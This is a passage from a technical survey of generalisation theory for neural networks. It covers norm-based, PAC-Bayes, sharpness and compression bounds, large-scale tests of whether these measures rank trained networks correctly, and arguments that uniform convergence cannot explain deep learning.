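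They then evaluated the bound with all its constants on two-layer ReLU networks for two tasks, distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 in 13,007 MNIST images and distinguishing aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The widest network had 262,144 hidden units and about 268 million weights. The bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks, which none of the earlier bounds in the comparison achieved.

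This norm bound is non-vacuous for heavily overparameterised networks, but by a lenient standard. It limits the gap between training and test loss, and a value below 1 can still exceed the 0.5 error rate of random guessing between two classes. The tasks are also easy, and training stopped once the training error was below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes through the data. Stopping early tends to keep the weights close to their starting values, which tightens the bound.

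In 2017, *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* obtained non-vacuous bounds for deep networks on MNIST by numerically optimising a PAC-Bayes bound rather than using a formula based on products of norms. These bounds apply to networks with random noise in the weights.

### Structured noise and transformers

The PAC-Bayes proof for spectral norms adds the same amount of noise to every weight, although some weights affect the output much more than others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, allow a different amount of noise in each direction. They use a sensitivity matrix to describe how strongly each direction affects the output, then choose the noise that minimises a bound on the KL term.

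Different assumptions about this matrix lead to different bounds. If only K directions matter in each layer, where K is the number of network outputs, then K replaces the width H. With H = 1,000 and K = 10, this reduces C by a factor of about ten, ignoring logarithms. For convolutional networks, the bound uses the norms of the small filters instead of the much larger matrices that apply them across an image. Without the assumed structure, the bound is weaker, with H² in place of H under the square root. All versions still multiply norms across layers, and Yi and colleagues report no numerical values for trained networks.

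Norm bounds for transformers must account for the number of tokens T as well as depth and width. Softmax attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of vectors from different positions. Its norm therefore cannot exceed the largest norm among those vectors, regardless of T. A cover still has to be accurate at all T positions of every training sequence, but for linear functions with bounded weights, the logarithm of the covering number grows only logarithmically with the number of points.

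Benjamin Edelman, Surbhi Goel, Sham Kakade and Cyril Zhang used this kind of argument in 2022 to prove a bound that grows logarithmically with T. In 2023, Jacob Trauger and Ambuj Tewari removed the dependence on T with different covering numbers. Unlike the context-length guarantee of Furuya and colleagues, these results do not require the input vectors to change gradually along the sequence. But errors can grow from one layer to the next, so the bounds can increase exponentially with depth when the norms are large.

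## Do scale-sensitive measures predict which trained networks generalise?

We can judge a generalisation bound by its value or by how it ranks trained networks. If the value is below 1, the bound guarantees something about new data. The ranking is correct if the bound is larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps.

A vacuous bound can still rank networks correctly. If three networks have generalisation gaps of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, bounds of 200, 500 and 1,000 are vacuous but put them in the right order. Loose steps in a proof often inflate every value by a similar factor, which leaves the order unchanged. Conversely, a bound of 0.4 for all three networks would be informative but would not distinguish them.

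The theorem behind a vacuous bound would still hold if the networks' generalisation gaps came in the opposite order, so it gives no reason to expect the bound to rank networks correctly. Only experiments can show whether such a bound ranks them well.

In learning theory, a complexity measure describes a whole class of functions, but these experiments also apply the term to individual trained networks. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) defines it as a measurement of one trained network that indicates how well the network generalises. Two networks with the same architecture have the same VC dimension but can have different path norms.

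### Random labels, bad solutions and extra width

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) asked whether a measure could explain three known facts: networks generalise from true labels but not from random ones, some networks that fit the training data perfectly generalise better than others, and wider networks often have lower test error than narrow ones.

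"Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning" tests four measures: the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, the product of their spectral norms, the path norm with absolute weights, and the path norm with squared weights. It divides each measure by the square of the margin, because the size of the weights alone mostly reflects how long the network was trained. It uses the 5th percentile of the margins on the training examples, since a few unusual examples can determine the smallest margin.

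For image classifiers trained on parts of CIFAR-10, all four measures were higher with random labels than with true ones, and the difference grew with the number of training examples. This agrees with the normalised-margin experiment of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky.

Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones, to produce good and bad solutions to the same problem. Every network fitted the 10,000 correct labels perfectly, but test error and the norm measures both rose with the number of random labels.

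They also tested sharpness, which measures how much the training error can increase when the weights change slightly. Sharpness alone predicted generalisation poorly. For smaller networks, it was lower after training on random labels than after training on true ones. It predicted generalisation better when combined with the size of the weights, as in a PAC-Bayes bound.

The measures were worst at explaining the effect of width. On MNIST, a two-layer network needed only 32 hidden units to fit the training data, but test error kept falling as Neyshabur and colleagues added more. The norm measures and the PAC-Bayes measure also fell up to 128 units. Beyond that, the Frobenius measure and the absolute path norm rose, and the PAC-Bayes measure no longer matched the test error. The squared path norm seemed to match it better, but its bound also contains the number of hidden units, and including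 that number removed the agreement.

### A comparison across thousands of networks

Random labels make an easy test, because they create much larger differences than those between networks in ordinary use. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, therefore used only true labels. They varied seven settings of a convolutional network, with three values for each:

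- batch size, the number of examples in each training step;
- dropout, the probability of randomly switching off units during training;
- learning rate, the size of the training steps;
- depth;
- width;
- weight decay;
- the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" tested more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 trained networks. It tried every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. Five repetitions and a second dataset of house numbers brought the total above 10,000.

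Each network trained until its training loss reached about 0.01. If all had trained for the same number of steps, some would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

The score was Kendall's rank correlation, τ. For every pair of networks, a measure gets +1 if its value is higher for the network with the larger generalisation gap and −1 if its value is higher for the other network. τ is the average of these results, so 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance and −1 means a fully reversed ranking. Without ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + τ)/2.

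A measure can get a good τ by tracking a single setting. One that ranked networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, then averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this average, called Ψ.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for four of the seven settings. The last row is a benchmark that ranks the networks by their true gaps after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

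| Measure | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Width | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension (upper bound) | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.83 | −0.72 | 0.53 | −0.17 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Frobenius norms, product | −0.20 | 0.54 | −0.91 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.12 |
| Frobenius norms, sum | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.91 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
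| Path norm | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The VC dimension changes only with depth and width. Deeper and wider networks had smaller generalisation gaps in this experiment, so ranking the networks by VC dimension predicted the order of their gaps worse than chance.

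The spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had separated true from random labels, but it did even worse here, ranking only about 23% of the pairs correctly. Reversing its ranking would give about 77%, more than the best measure in the table. The bound is therefore related to generalisation, but in the opposite direction to the one expected from the theory.

The margin alone barely predicted generalisation. Its score was only about 0.12 in size, and Jiang and colleagues print it with opposite signs in two of their tables. Dividing the product of spectral norms by the margin didn't help either, since τ only went from −0.56 to −0.57.

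The best measure was a version of sharpness that accounts for the size of the weights. It is based on the largest relative change in the weights, in the worst direction, that keeps the training error at or below 10%. A network that can withstand only small changes gets a high value. This measure ranked about 74% of the pairs correctly, and its Ψ was slightly above the noisy benchmark's.

However, this measure is only one part of a bound. The complete bound had a Ψ of −0.06, so turning sharpness into a guarantee removed the measure's ability to rank networks.

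### Why norms can rise while the gap falls

How bounds combine layers is part of the explanation. The two Frobenius measures in the table use the same norms and score the same on every setting except depth, where the product scores −0.91 and the sum +0.91. The product can grow with depth even when each layer has smaller weights, because it has more factors. Replacing the product with the sum raises Ψ from 0.12 to 0.38.

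Noise in training is another cause. Dropout usually reduces the generalisation gap, but in these experiments it also increased most norms. Jiang and colleagues found this surprising, because a larger norm should mean more capacity to overfit. Dropout probably increases the norms because it makes the training data harder to fit, so the weights have to move further before the loss reaches 0.01. Their other results fit this explanation. Among networks that differed only in dropout, those that took more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller gaps (τ = −0.86).

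A higher learning rate carries the weights further from where they started, and networks trained with one often generalise better. Distance from the starting weights therefore scored −0.72 for changes in learning rate, although a bound that uses this distance allows a larger generalisation gap for such networks.

These results are consistent with the theorems, because an upper bound on the generalisation gap can rise from 1,000 to 2,000 and remain correct while the gap itself falls from 0.15 to 0.10. But they weaken the argument that networks generalise because training keeps their norms small, since the settings that improved generalisation often made the norms larger.

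### Requiring success under every change

A measure's average score can hide poor performance in some settings. For example, a measure that orders 90% of pairs of networks correctly when the batch size changes and 40% when the depth changes has an average of 65%, but it doesn't explain the effect of depth. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that a theory should predict reasonably well across all the experimental settings it is meant to cover, and therefore judges measures by how often they get the order wrong in the settings where they do worst. No existing measure did better than random guessing by this standard.

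The results for individual changes were more encouraging. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, and norm measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did. The effects of width and depth were hard to predict with any measure, although some measures based on PAC-Bayes succeeded in a large share of cases.

Norm measures differ a great deal from one another, so the result for learning rates need not conflict with the spectral bound's poor score. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the Frobenius product scored +0.54 for changes in learning rate, while the spectral bound scored −0.67.

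The evidence therefore supports different measures for different changes. Norms divided by margins distinguish true labels from random ones. For changes in depth, the path norm and sharpness work well in small convolutional networks, while products of norms fail. Changes in width remain hard to predict, with no score above 0.27 in the table apart from the benchmark. (The benchmark itself reached only 0.36, so the three widths differed little in their gaps.)

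Recent work has not removed these doubts. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile. Jiang and colleagues' measures that combine sharpness and norms had Ψ values of 0.36 and 0.40, which *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) takes as a sign of limited explanatory power. That paper returns to treating sharpness and complexity as a pair rather than merging them into one number. It tests many such pairs on the original data instead of comparing true with random labels.

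### Counting the directions that features use

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measure a trained network's complexity by how many dimensions its features occupy. The features at a layer are the outputs of its units. For example, if a layer has 4,096 units whose outputs are strongly correlated, the features of all training examples may lie close to a 15-dimensional space.

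Their theory starts from a probability distribution over functions that is fixed before training, as in PAC-Bayes. The pointwise dimension of a trained network at scale ε is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a random draw from this distribution lies within ε of the network. The distance is the root-mean-square difference in loss. Apart from constants and a small term for the confidence level, the generalisation gap is at most

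ε + √(pointwise dimension/m).

If one draw in a million is close enough, the dimension is 13.8, and with m = 50,000 the square root is 0.017. A larger ε makes p larger and the dimension smaller, so the bound uses the best compromise between a small ε and a small dimension.

The pointwise dimension is closely related to the covers that link fat-shattering to test error. A covering number has to account for the function in the class that is hardest to approximate, whereas the pointwise dimension is defined separately for each function. A simple solution can therefore have a low pointwise dimension even if the class also contains very complicated functions.

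For a deep network, p is far too small to calculate by random sampling. Li and Xu instead derive an upper limit on the dimension, which they call the Riemannian Dimension. They replace the weights one layer at a time and track how much the output changes. A change to a layer's weights matters only through how it acts on the features entering that layer, so changes in directions not present in those features have no effect.

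For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units whose incoming features occupy 15 directions, only 15 combinations of weights matter for each unit, or 4,096 × 15 = 61,440 numbers in all. The distribution has to be fixed before it is known which 15 directions training will use, so it must also cover the possible choices, which adds about 61,000 more. The total is about 123,000, compared with 16.8 million weights in the layer.

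In general, each layer contributes

(number of inputs + number of units) × (effective rank of the incoming features) × (a logarithmic factor).

The effective rank counts the directions in which the features vary enough to matter at scale ε. The logarithmic factor depends on the size of the weights and on how much later layers can amplify a change. If the features vary mainly in a few directions, weight size and amplification affect the bound only through logarithms, whereas earlier norm bounds multiply them.

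The theorem covers fully connected networks with a bounded loss and activation functions whose slope is at most 1. Its unconditional version depends on the features of the whole data distribution, which nobody can observe. A second version uses only the training sample, but it assumes that new data vary mainly in the same directions as the training data. Li and Xu leave open how to verify this assumption.

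They calculated the measure for networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always had 2,048 units, while the width of the other seven varied. The last column shows √(dimension/m), where m = 60,000.

| Width | Weights | Gap | Spectral bound | VC figure | Riemannian Dimension | √(dimension/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 million | 0.0205 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁸ | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 32.7 |
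| 128 | 6.2 million | 0.0187 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 9.6 × 10⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁷ | 31.9 |
| 256 | 6.7 million | 0.0191 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁷ | 30.5 |
| 512 | 8.4 million | 0.0186 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁷ | 29.8 |
| 1,024 | 14 million | 0.0215 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁷ | 29.6 |
| 2,048 | 35 million | 0.0160 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 28.8 |
| 4,096 | 115 million | 0.0210 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁷ | 28.3 |

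The Riemannian Dimension falls as the networks grow, while the VC figure rises more than twentyfold. For the widest network, √(dimension/m) is about 28 with the Riemannian Dimension and 596 with the VC figure. This is a large improvement, but the bound is still vacuous. Even without constants, it would fall below 1 only with more than 48 million training images.

On MNIST, the Riemannian Dimension ranks the networks no better than chance, ordering 11 of the 21 pairs correctly. The VC figure orders 10 correctly and the spectral bound 13. The generalisation gap does not shrink steadily with width, and it is almost the same for the narrowest and widest networks. All the gaps lie between 0.016 and 0.022, and with 10,000 test images, chance alone can shift each of them by 0.001 or more. This experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against any of the three measures.

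The fall in the measure must come from its logarithmic factors, because the sum of (inputs + units) × rank over all layers rises from about 15 million in the narrowest network to 18 million in the widest. This sum rises even though the ranks shrink. In the widest network, most later layers use only 12 to 22 of 4,096 directions, but the first three layers still account for most of the total.

The results for CIFAR-10 are clearer. Here Li and Xu used convolutional residual networks (ResNets) and varied the depth.

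| Layers | Weights | Gap | VC figure | Riemannian Dimension | √(dimension/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 0.0752 | 6.7 × 10⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁶ | 13.3 |
| 32 | 0.46 million | 0.0695 | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 14.1 |
| 44 | 0.66 million | 0.0627 | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 11.3 |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 0.0637 | 6.5 × 10⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁶ | 10.2 |
| 74 | 1.14 million | 0.0615 | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 8.0 |
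| 110 | 1.72 million | 0.0576 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 7.2 |

The Riemannian Dimension orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, and the VC figure only one. But ranking the networks by depth alone, with the deepest first, gets 14 pairs right. When only depth varies, any quantity that falls as depth increases will look like a good predictor. A more demanding test would vary several settings at once, as Jiang and colleagues did.

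The ResNet values also rest on approximations. Li and Xu treat the networks as fully connected and estimate the effective ranks from random projections. They approximate the sensitivity of later layers by multiplying spectral norms, which they acknowledge does not by itself guarantee a valid bound. For the 110-layer network, the calculated effective rank of the input images is zero. The images vary in many directions, so the zero must come from the weighting in the formula. This could happen if, for example, most later layers have spectral norms below 1, which would make their product over a hundred layers tiny.

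In both experiments, Li and Xu chose ε separately for each network to minimise the bound. Their tables list the resulting dimensions but not the values of ε, so the dimensions may differ partly because they were measured at different scales.

The measure also fell by orders of magnitude during training, after a short initial phase, while the VC dimension stayed the same. This suggests that training favours solutions with simple features, but it doesn't establish that this simplicity causes the networks to generalise.

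### Interventions and language models

One way to look for a causal effect is to change a measure directly and see whether test error changes too. Becker and colleagues did this with their measure of how easily a network's features identify individual training images. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, which replaces fully certain labels with slightly uncertain ones, all lowered the measure, as expected of a complexity measure. But penalising it directly had mixed effects on test accuracy.

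Recent work on language models has made more progress on tightening bounds than on ranking networks by how well they generalise. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) obtain non-vacuous bounds for several kinds of network, including the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2 when used to classify product reviews. They train a simpler surrogate model that has a good error bound, then use unlabelled data to bound how often the two models disagree. If the surrogate's error is at most 8% and the models disagree on at most 3% of new examples, the original model's error is at most 11%.

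The complexity of the original network does not appear in this bound. The method can therefore guarantee that a large network generalises, but the only explanation it offers is that a simpler model makes nearly the same predictions.

*Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of Rademacher complexity to choose between optimisers while fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B, but it measures the complexity of individual weight updates, not of trained models. Neither work ranks language models by their generalisation gaps, so the evidence on ranking still comes almost entirely from image classifiers.

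### The missing measurement of fat(γ)

None of these comparisons measures the fat-shattering dimension itself, although Jiang and colleagues test more than 40 measures, including a VC bound, margins and many norms.

Measuring the fat-shattering dimension directly would be extremely difficult. Showing that a network class γ-shatters just 100 images would require finding suitable weights for each of 2¹⁰⁰ labellings. Establishing an upper limit is even harder, because it requires proving that no larger set of images can be γ-shattered, whatever the thresholds. Researchers can test how well a network fits a few random labellings at a given margin, but failure might only mean that training missed a solution.

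It is also unclear which function class to measure. If the weights are unbounded, fat(γ) is the same at every scale and for all networks with the same architecture, so we cannot use it to rank them. If we bound a norm of the weights, the ranking depends on which norm we choose, and the experiments show that this choice can reverse the result.

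## Can a measure of a whole class of networks explain generalisation at all?

VC, fat-shattering and norm bounds all rely on uniform convergence over a class of functions. Researchers responded to the random-label experiments by shrinking the class, for example to networks with small norms or large margins. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this strategy can fail however small the class becomes.

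### Norms that grow with the training set

A bound that explains generalisation should fall as the training set grows, because test error does. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a five-layer network with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST samples of different sizes. They updated the weights after each example and stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

Test error fell like m^(−0.43) as the number of training examples, m, grew. But the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least like m^0.4. As a result, the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and its PAC-Bayes counterpart both grew at least like m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the test error by a factor of 2.7 but raises the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

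Choosing a larger γ did not remove the growth. Measuring distances from a better reference point would not help either, because two networks that started from the same weights but trained on different samples also ended up further apart as m grew. A VC bound based on the number of weights is far too large, but it does fall like 1/√m.

Norm bounds can get worse with more data in an ordinary training run on an easy task, but whether they do depends on how the network is trained. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, and *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* found that most measures correctly predicted the effect of more data.

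### A good classifier that uniform convergence cannot certify

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which uniform convergence provably fails. It needs only a linear classifier:

1. Each input has a signal part with a few coordinates and a noise part with D coordinates, where D is much larger than m. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise is Gaussian, has a squared length of about 32 and is unrelated to the label.
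2. The weights start at zero. Training takes one gradient step per example, which adds y times the input to the weights. The signal weights end up as 2mu, and the noise weights are the sum of the m noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.
3. On a new example, the signal contributes 2mu·2yu = 4y to the output, which is a margin of 4. The new noise vector is almost at right angles to the stored ones, so it adds only a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D). For D = 1,000m this is about 1, and the classifier makes about one mistake in 25,000.
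4. On a training example, the noise vector also meets its own copy in the weights, which adds its squared length of 32. The margin is about 36.
5. Now reverse the noise in every training example but keep the signals and labels. The copy in the weights contributes −32 instead, so the margin is about −28 and the classifier gets every example wrong.

The reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform-convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of all possible samples, but it has to exclude the same samples for every function. If δ is at most 1/4, the bound must therefore still cover a sample on which some classifier with a test error near 0 has an error of 1. This forces it to be close to 1.

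By the theorem, for any ε and large enough D, the generalisation gap is at most ε, but the smallest valid uniform-convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. This is true even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces from the samples the bound covers. Replacing the error rate with a ramp loss that also penalises margins below γ does not help either, since no choice of γ gives a guarantee below 1/2.

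Fat-shattering bounds fail in this example too. Suppose the noise in each training example can have a plus or a minus sign. All 2^m versions of the sample are equally likely, and training on each version gives a classifier. On the i-th original input, this classifier outputs 4yᵢ from the signal, plus or minus about 32 depending on the chosen sign. With thresholds at 4yᵢ and D = 1,000m, the classifiers realise well over half of all patterns of outputs above and below the thresholds, with every output more than 25 from its threshold. By Pajor's result, they shatter at least half of the points at that distance, so fat(25) is at least m/2. Bartlett's 1996 bound uses fat(γ/16), so it is vacuous for any γ up to the training margin of 36. For a γ well above 36, every training example counts as a margin error, so the bound is vacuous there too.

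Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network, by experiment instead of proof. They used 1,000-dimensional inputs, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. A two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units learned to separate the classes, and its test error fell like 1/√m as the number of training points, m, grew. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives an equally likely sample. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were about 65,000. But when they increased the outer radius to 2, the network classified the moved points correctly, so the argument no longer applied.

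They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions near the training points. The distortions are too rare to affect test error, but they make the class look complex. It is unclear how closely the linear example resembles real networks. Its margins are nine times larger on training points than on new ones, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* reports no strong evidence that this kind of skew causes the bounds to fail in practice. The results also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

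### One-sided bounds and surrogates

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that the theorem rules out a stronger condition than a guarantee needs. In the example, a good classifier does badly on one particular sample. A guarantee of low test error only has to exclude the opposite case, where a bad classifier does well on the training sample.

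Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions, but argue that the standard tools, including the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and covering numbers, all give bounds of this kind. PAC-Bayes bounds look one-sided, but one common way of turning them into bounds for a single network cannot give a value below about 0.22 in the linear example, where the true error is close to zero.

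Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy gave a different reply in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020). They apply uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate for the learned predictor. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives such a surrogate. Only a few weights remain, so uniform convergence gives a small bound on the surrogate's error. The surrogate disagrees with the original classifier on about one new example in 25,000. Adding this disagreement rate to the surrogate's bound gives a small bound for the original classifier.

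This makes uniform convergence usable again, but the class it applies to no longer contains the learned classifier. The calculation also uses the known distribution of the noise, and for an image classifier there is no simple way to tell which part of the weights is noise.

### Fitting noisy labels exactly

Bartlett and Long proved a limit on guarantees of good performance. They studied linear regression with noisy labels and more weights than examples, where the learner chooses the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. Under suitable conditions, this method predicts almost as well as possible even though it fits the noise.

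Their theorem is about formulas that bound the excess error, which is how far the average squared error lies above the lowest possible value. It makes three assumptions:

- The formula depends only on the learned function, the number of examples and δ.
- It is valid for every distribution whose inputs and labels have a suitably limited spread.
- Its value never grows by more than a constant factor when the sample grows to at most twice its size.

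For any such formula, there are ordinary distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the true excess error is at most a constant divided by √m. Yet for most sample sizes, the formula gives a value above a fixed constant at least half the time.

The proof compares two data sources. One is a pool of 2m inputs, from which the learner draws about 1.39m times with replacement. These draws include about half of the pool, and about 35% of the pool exactly once. For an input drawn once, the fitted function outputs the noisy label from training, so its expected squared error on a new label for that input is twice the noise variance. The minimum possible error is the noise variance itself, so the excess error over the whole pool is at least about 0.35 times the noise variance, however large m is.

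The other source draws fresh Gaussian inputs that never repeat, and the excess error there goes to zero. But the shortest exact fit depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label of each, so it has the same distribution for both sources if the label noise is suitably adjusted. A formula that uses only the fitted function therefore gives the same range of values for both, and those values must be large enough to cover the error on the pool.

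This theorem applies whether or not the proof of the formula uses uniform convergence. It covers a bound on squared error calculated from the fat-shattering dimension of the class of all functions whose weight vectors are no longer than the learned one. It does not cover a bound that also uses the training inputs, since repeated inputs would reveal the pool. It also does not cover margin bounds for classification, although Bartlett and Long doubt whether a network that fits noisy labels exactly could have small norms relative to its fit.

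### Estimates that would have to be right everywhere

The theorem of Gastpar and colleagues described earlier is broader, but it rules out something weaker, an estimate of the test error that is accurate to better than about 1/8 for all distributions and all learning algorithms.

The figure of 1/8 comes from comparing two learners on a shattered set of d points. With m = d/2 examples, at least half of the points remain unseen. One learner always returns the same function, which happens to be the true labelling, so its test error is 0. The other picks at random among the functions that fit the sample, so it mislabels about half of the unseen points and its test error is at least about 1/4. Both learners can return the same function after the same sample, and no estimate is within 1/8 of both errors.

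A fat-shattering bound uses the class, the margins on the sample and the learned function, so it falls under this theorem if the VC dimension of the class is at least 2m. Gastpar and colleagues would also include bounds based on spectral, Frobenius and path norms, though they acknowledge that this classification is debatable. But the theorem does not rule out a tight fat-shattering bound for a particular pairing of data and algorithm, such as photographs and stochastic gradient descent.

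Gastpar and colleagues prove that the estimator has limits even when it is given a full description of the learning algorithm. One of their examples has 11 labels, about as many as MNIST or CIFAR-10. Each input is a list of d numbers from 0 to 10, and the true label is the remainder when a weighted sum of these numbers is divided by 11. Any two different functions of this kind agree on exactly 1/11 of all inputs, so a learned one has a test error of either 0 or 10/11.

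With fewer than d examples, several functions fit the data, and the learner must favour some of them over others. It succeeds when the true function is one it favours, but the training data often look the same when it isn't. No estimator is guaranteed to come within 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time, and guessing either 0 or 10/11 by coin toss succeeds half the time. A learner can therefore generalise well without anyone being able to be sure of it from the training data.

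### Scoring a single solution by its file size

Instead of measuring a whole class, we can give each function its own complexity. The simplest method is the countable-hypothesis bound, which *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Gordon Wilson, recommends alongside PAC-Bayes. Before seeing the data, we give every possible function h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then has a test error of at most

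(training error) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each function separately, with a permitted failure probability of P(h)δ, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. If N functions all have weight 1/N, the result is essentially the bound for finite classes. Unequal weights allow the class to be infinite, but the bound is worse for functions with little weight.

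A natural choice of P gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions. If a compressed file of C bits is enough to reconstruct the trained network, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The architecture and the program that reads the file do not count towards C as long as they do not depend on the training data. The table shows the added term for m = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10, and δ = 0.05.

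| File size | Added term |
|---|---|
| 42 bytes | 0.05 |
| 1 kilobyte (8,000 bits) | 0.24 |
| 10 kilobytes | 0.74 |
| 100 kilobytes | 2.4 |
| 6.6 megabytes (small Inception, uncompressed) | 19 |

A network compressed to one kilobyte with a training error of 5% therefore has a test error of at most 29%, however many weights it had originally.

This measure can distinguish true labels from random ones. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains all their information, about 166,000 bits or 21 kilobytes. For most random labellings, no compression method can shrink the network below about that size. The added term is then at least about 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. True labels have patterns, so a network that fits them may compress much further.

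But scoring functions individually does not by itself avoid the problem Nagarajan and Kolter found. Their argument also covers bounds with a different value for each function, and making the countable-hypothesis bound two-sided adds only an extra ln 2. In the linear example, the added term must therefore be close to 1 for most of the classifiers that training produces. This means no code fixed in advance can describe them in fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example, or 18 kilobytes for 50,000 examples.

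Deleting the noise weights makes the classifier easy to compress, but the resulting bound applies only to the compressed classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that other successful bounds for modified networks may work in the same way, because compressing a network or adding noise to it can remove the distortions near the training points.

### Bounds for large networks and language models

In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters, as Wilson reports. The bound holds with at least 95% probability.

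For language models, the number of examples again depends on whether an example is a token or a sequence. The uncompressed weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 6.5 trillion bits. If its 1.9 billion training sequences are the examples, the added term is about 34. If all 15.6 trillion tokens counted as independent examples, the term would be 0.38. Tokens are not independent, so the basic formula does not apply to them. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues adapted the theory to use tokens as data points.

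The usual loss for language models, −log of the probability given to the correct token, is a further difficulty because it has no upper limit. One solution is to smooth the predictions so that every probability stays above a small positive constant. Wilson reports that such methods give non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters, and that the bounds can get tighter as models grow, because larger models compress better after training. Marc Finzi and colleagues (2025) developed bounds that describe the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of training data.

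Bazinet and colleagues bound a network's error rate by taking an error bound for a surrogate and adding an allowance for disagreement between the two. Their method also works for networks that are hard to compress. The table gives their bounds, each with 99% confidence, on the error rates of an unmodified convolutional network for MNIST and an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
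|---|---|---|
| Measured test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Norm-based bound | 3.1 × 10⁸% | 3.8 × 10²¹% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |

The error bound for the compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate is 20.2%, and the allowance for disagreement adds the other 14.9 points. The surrogate trained on a random subset gives the tightest bounds, but its own guarantee comes from ordinary testing on the examples left out of that subset, which involves no measure of complexity.

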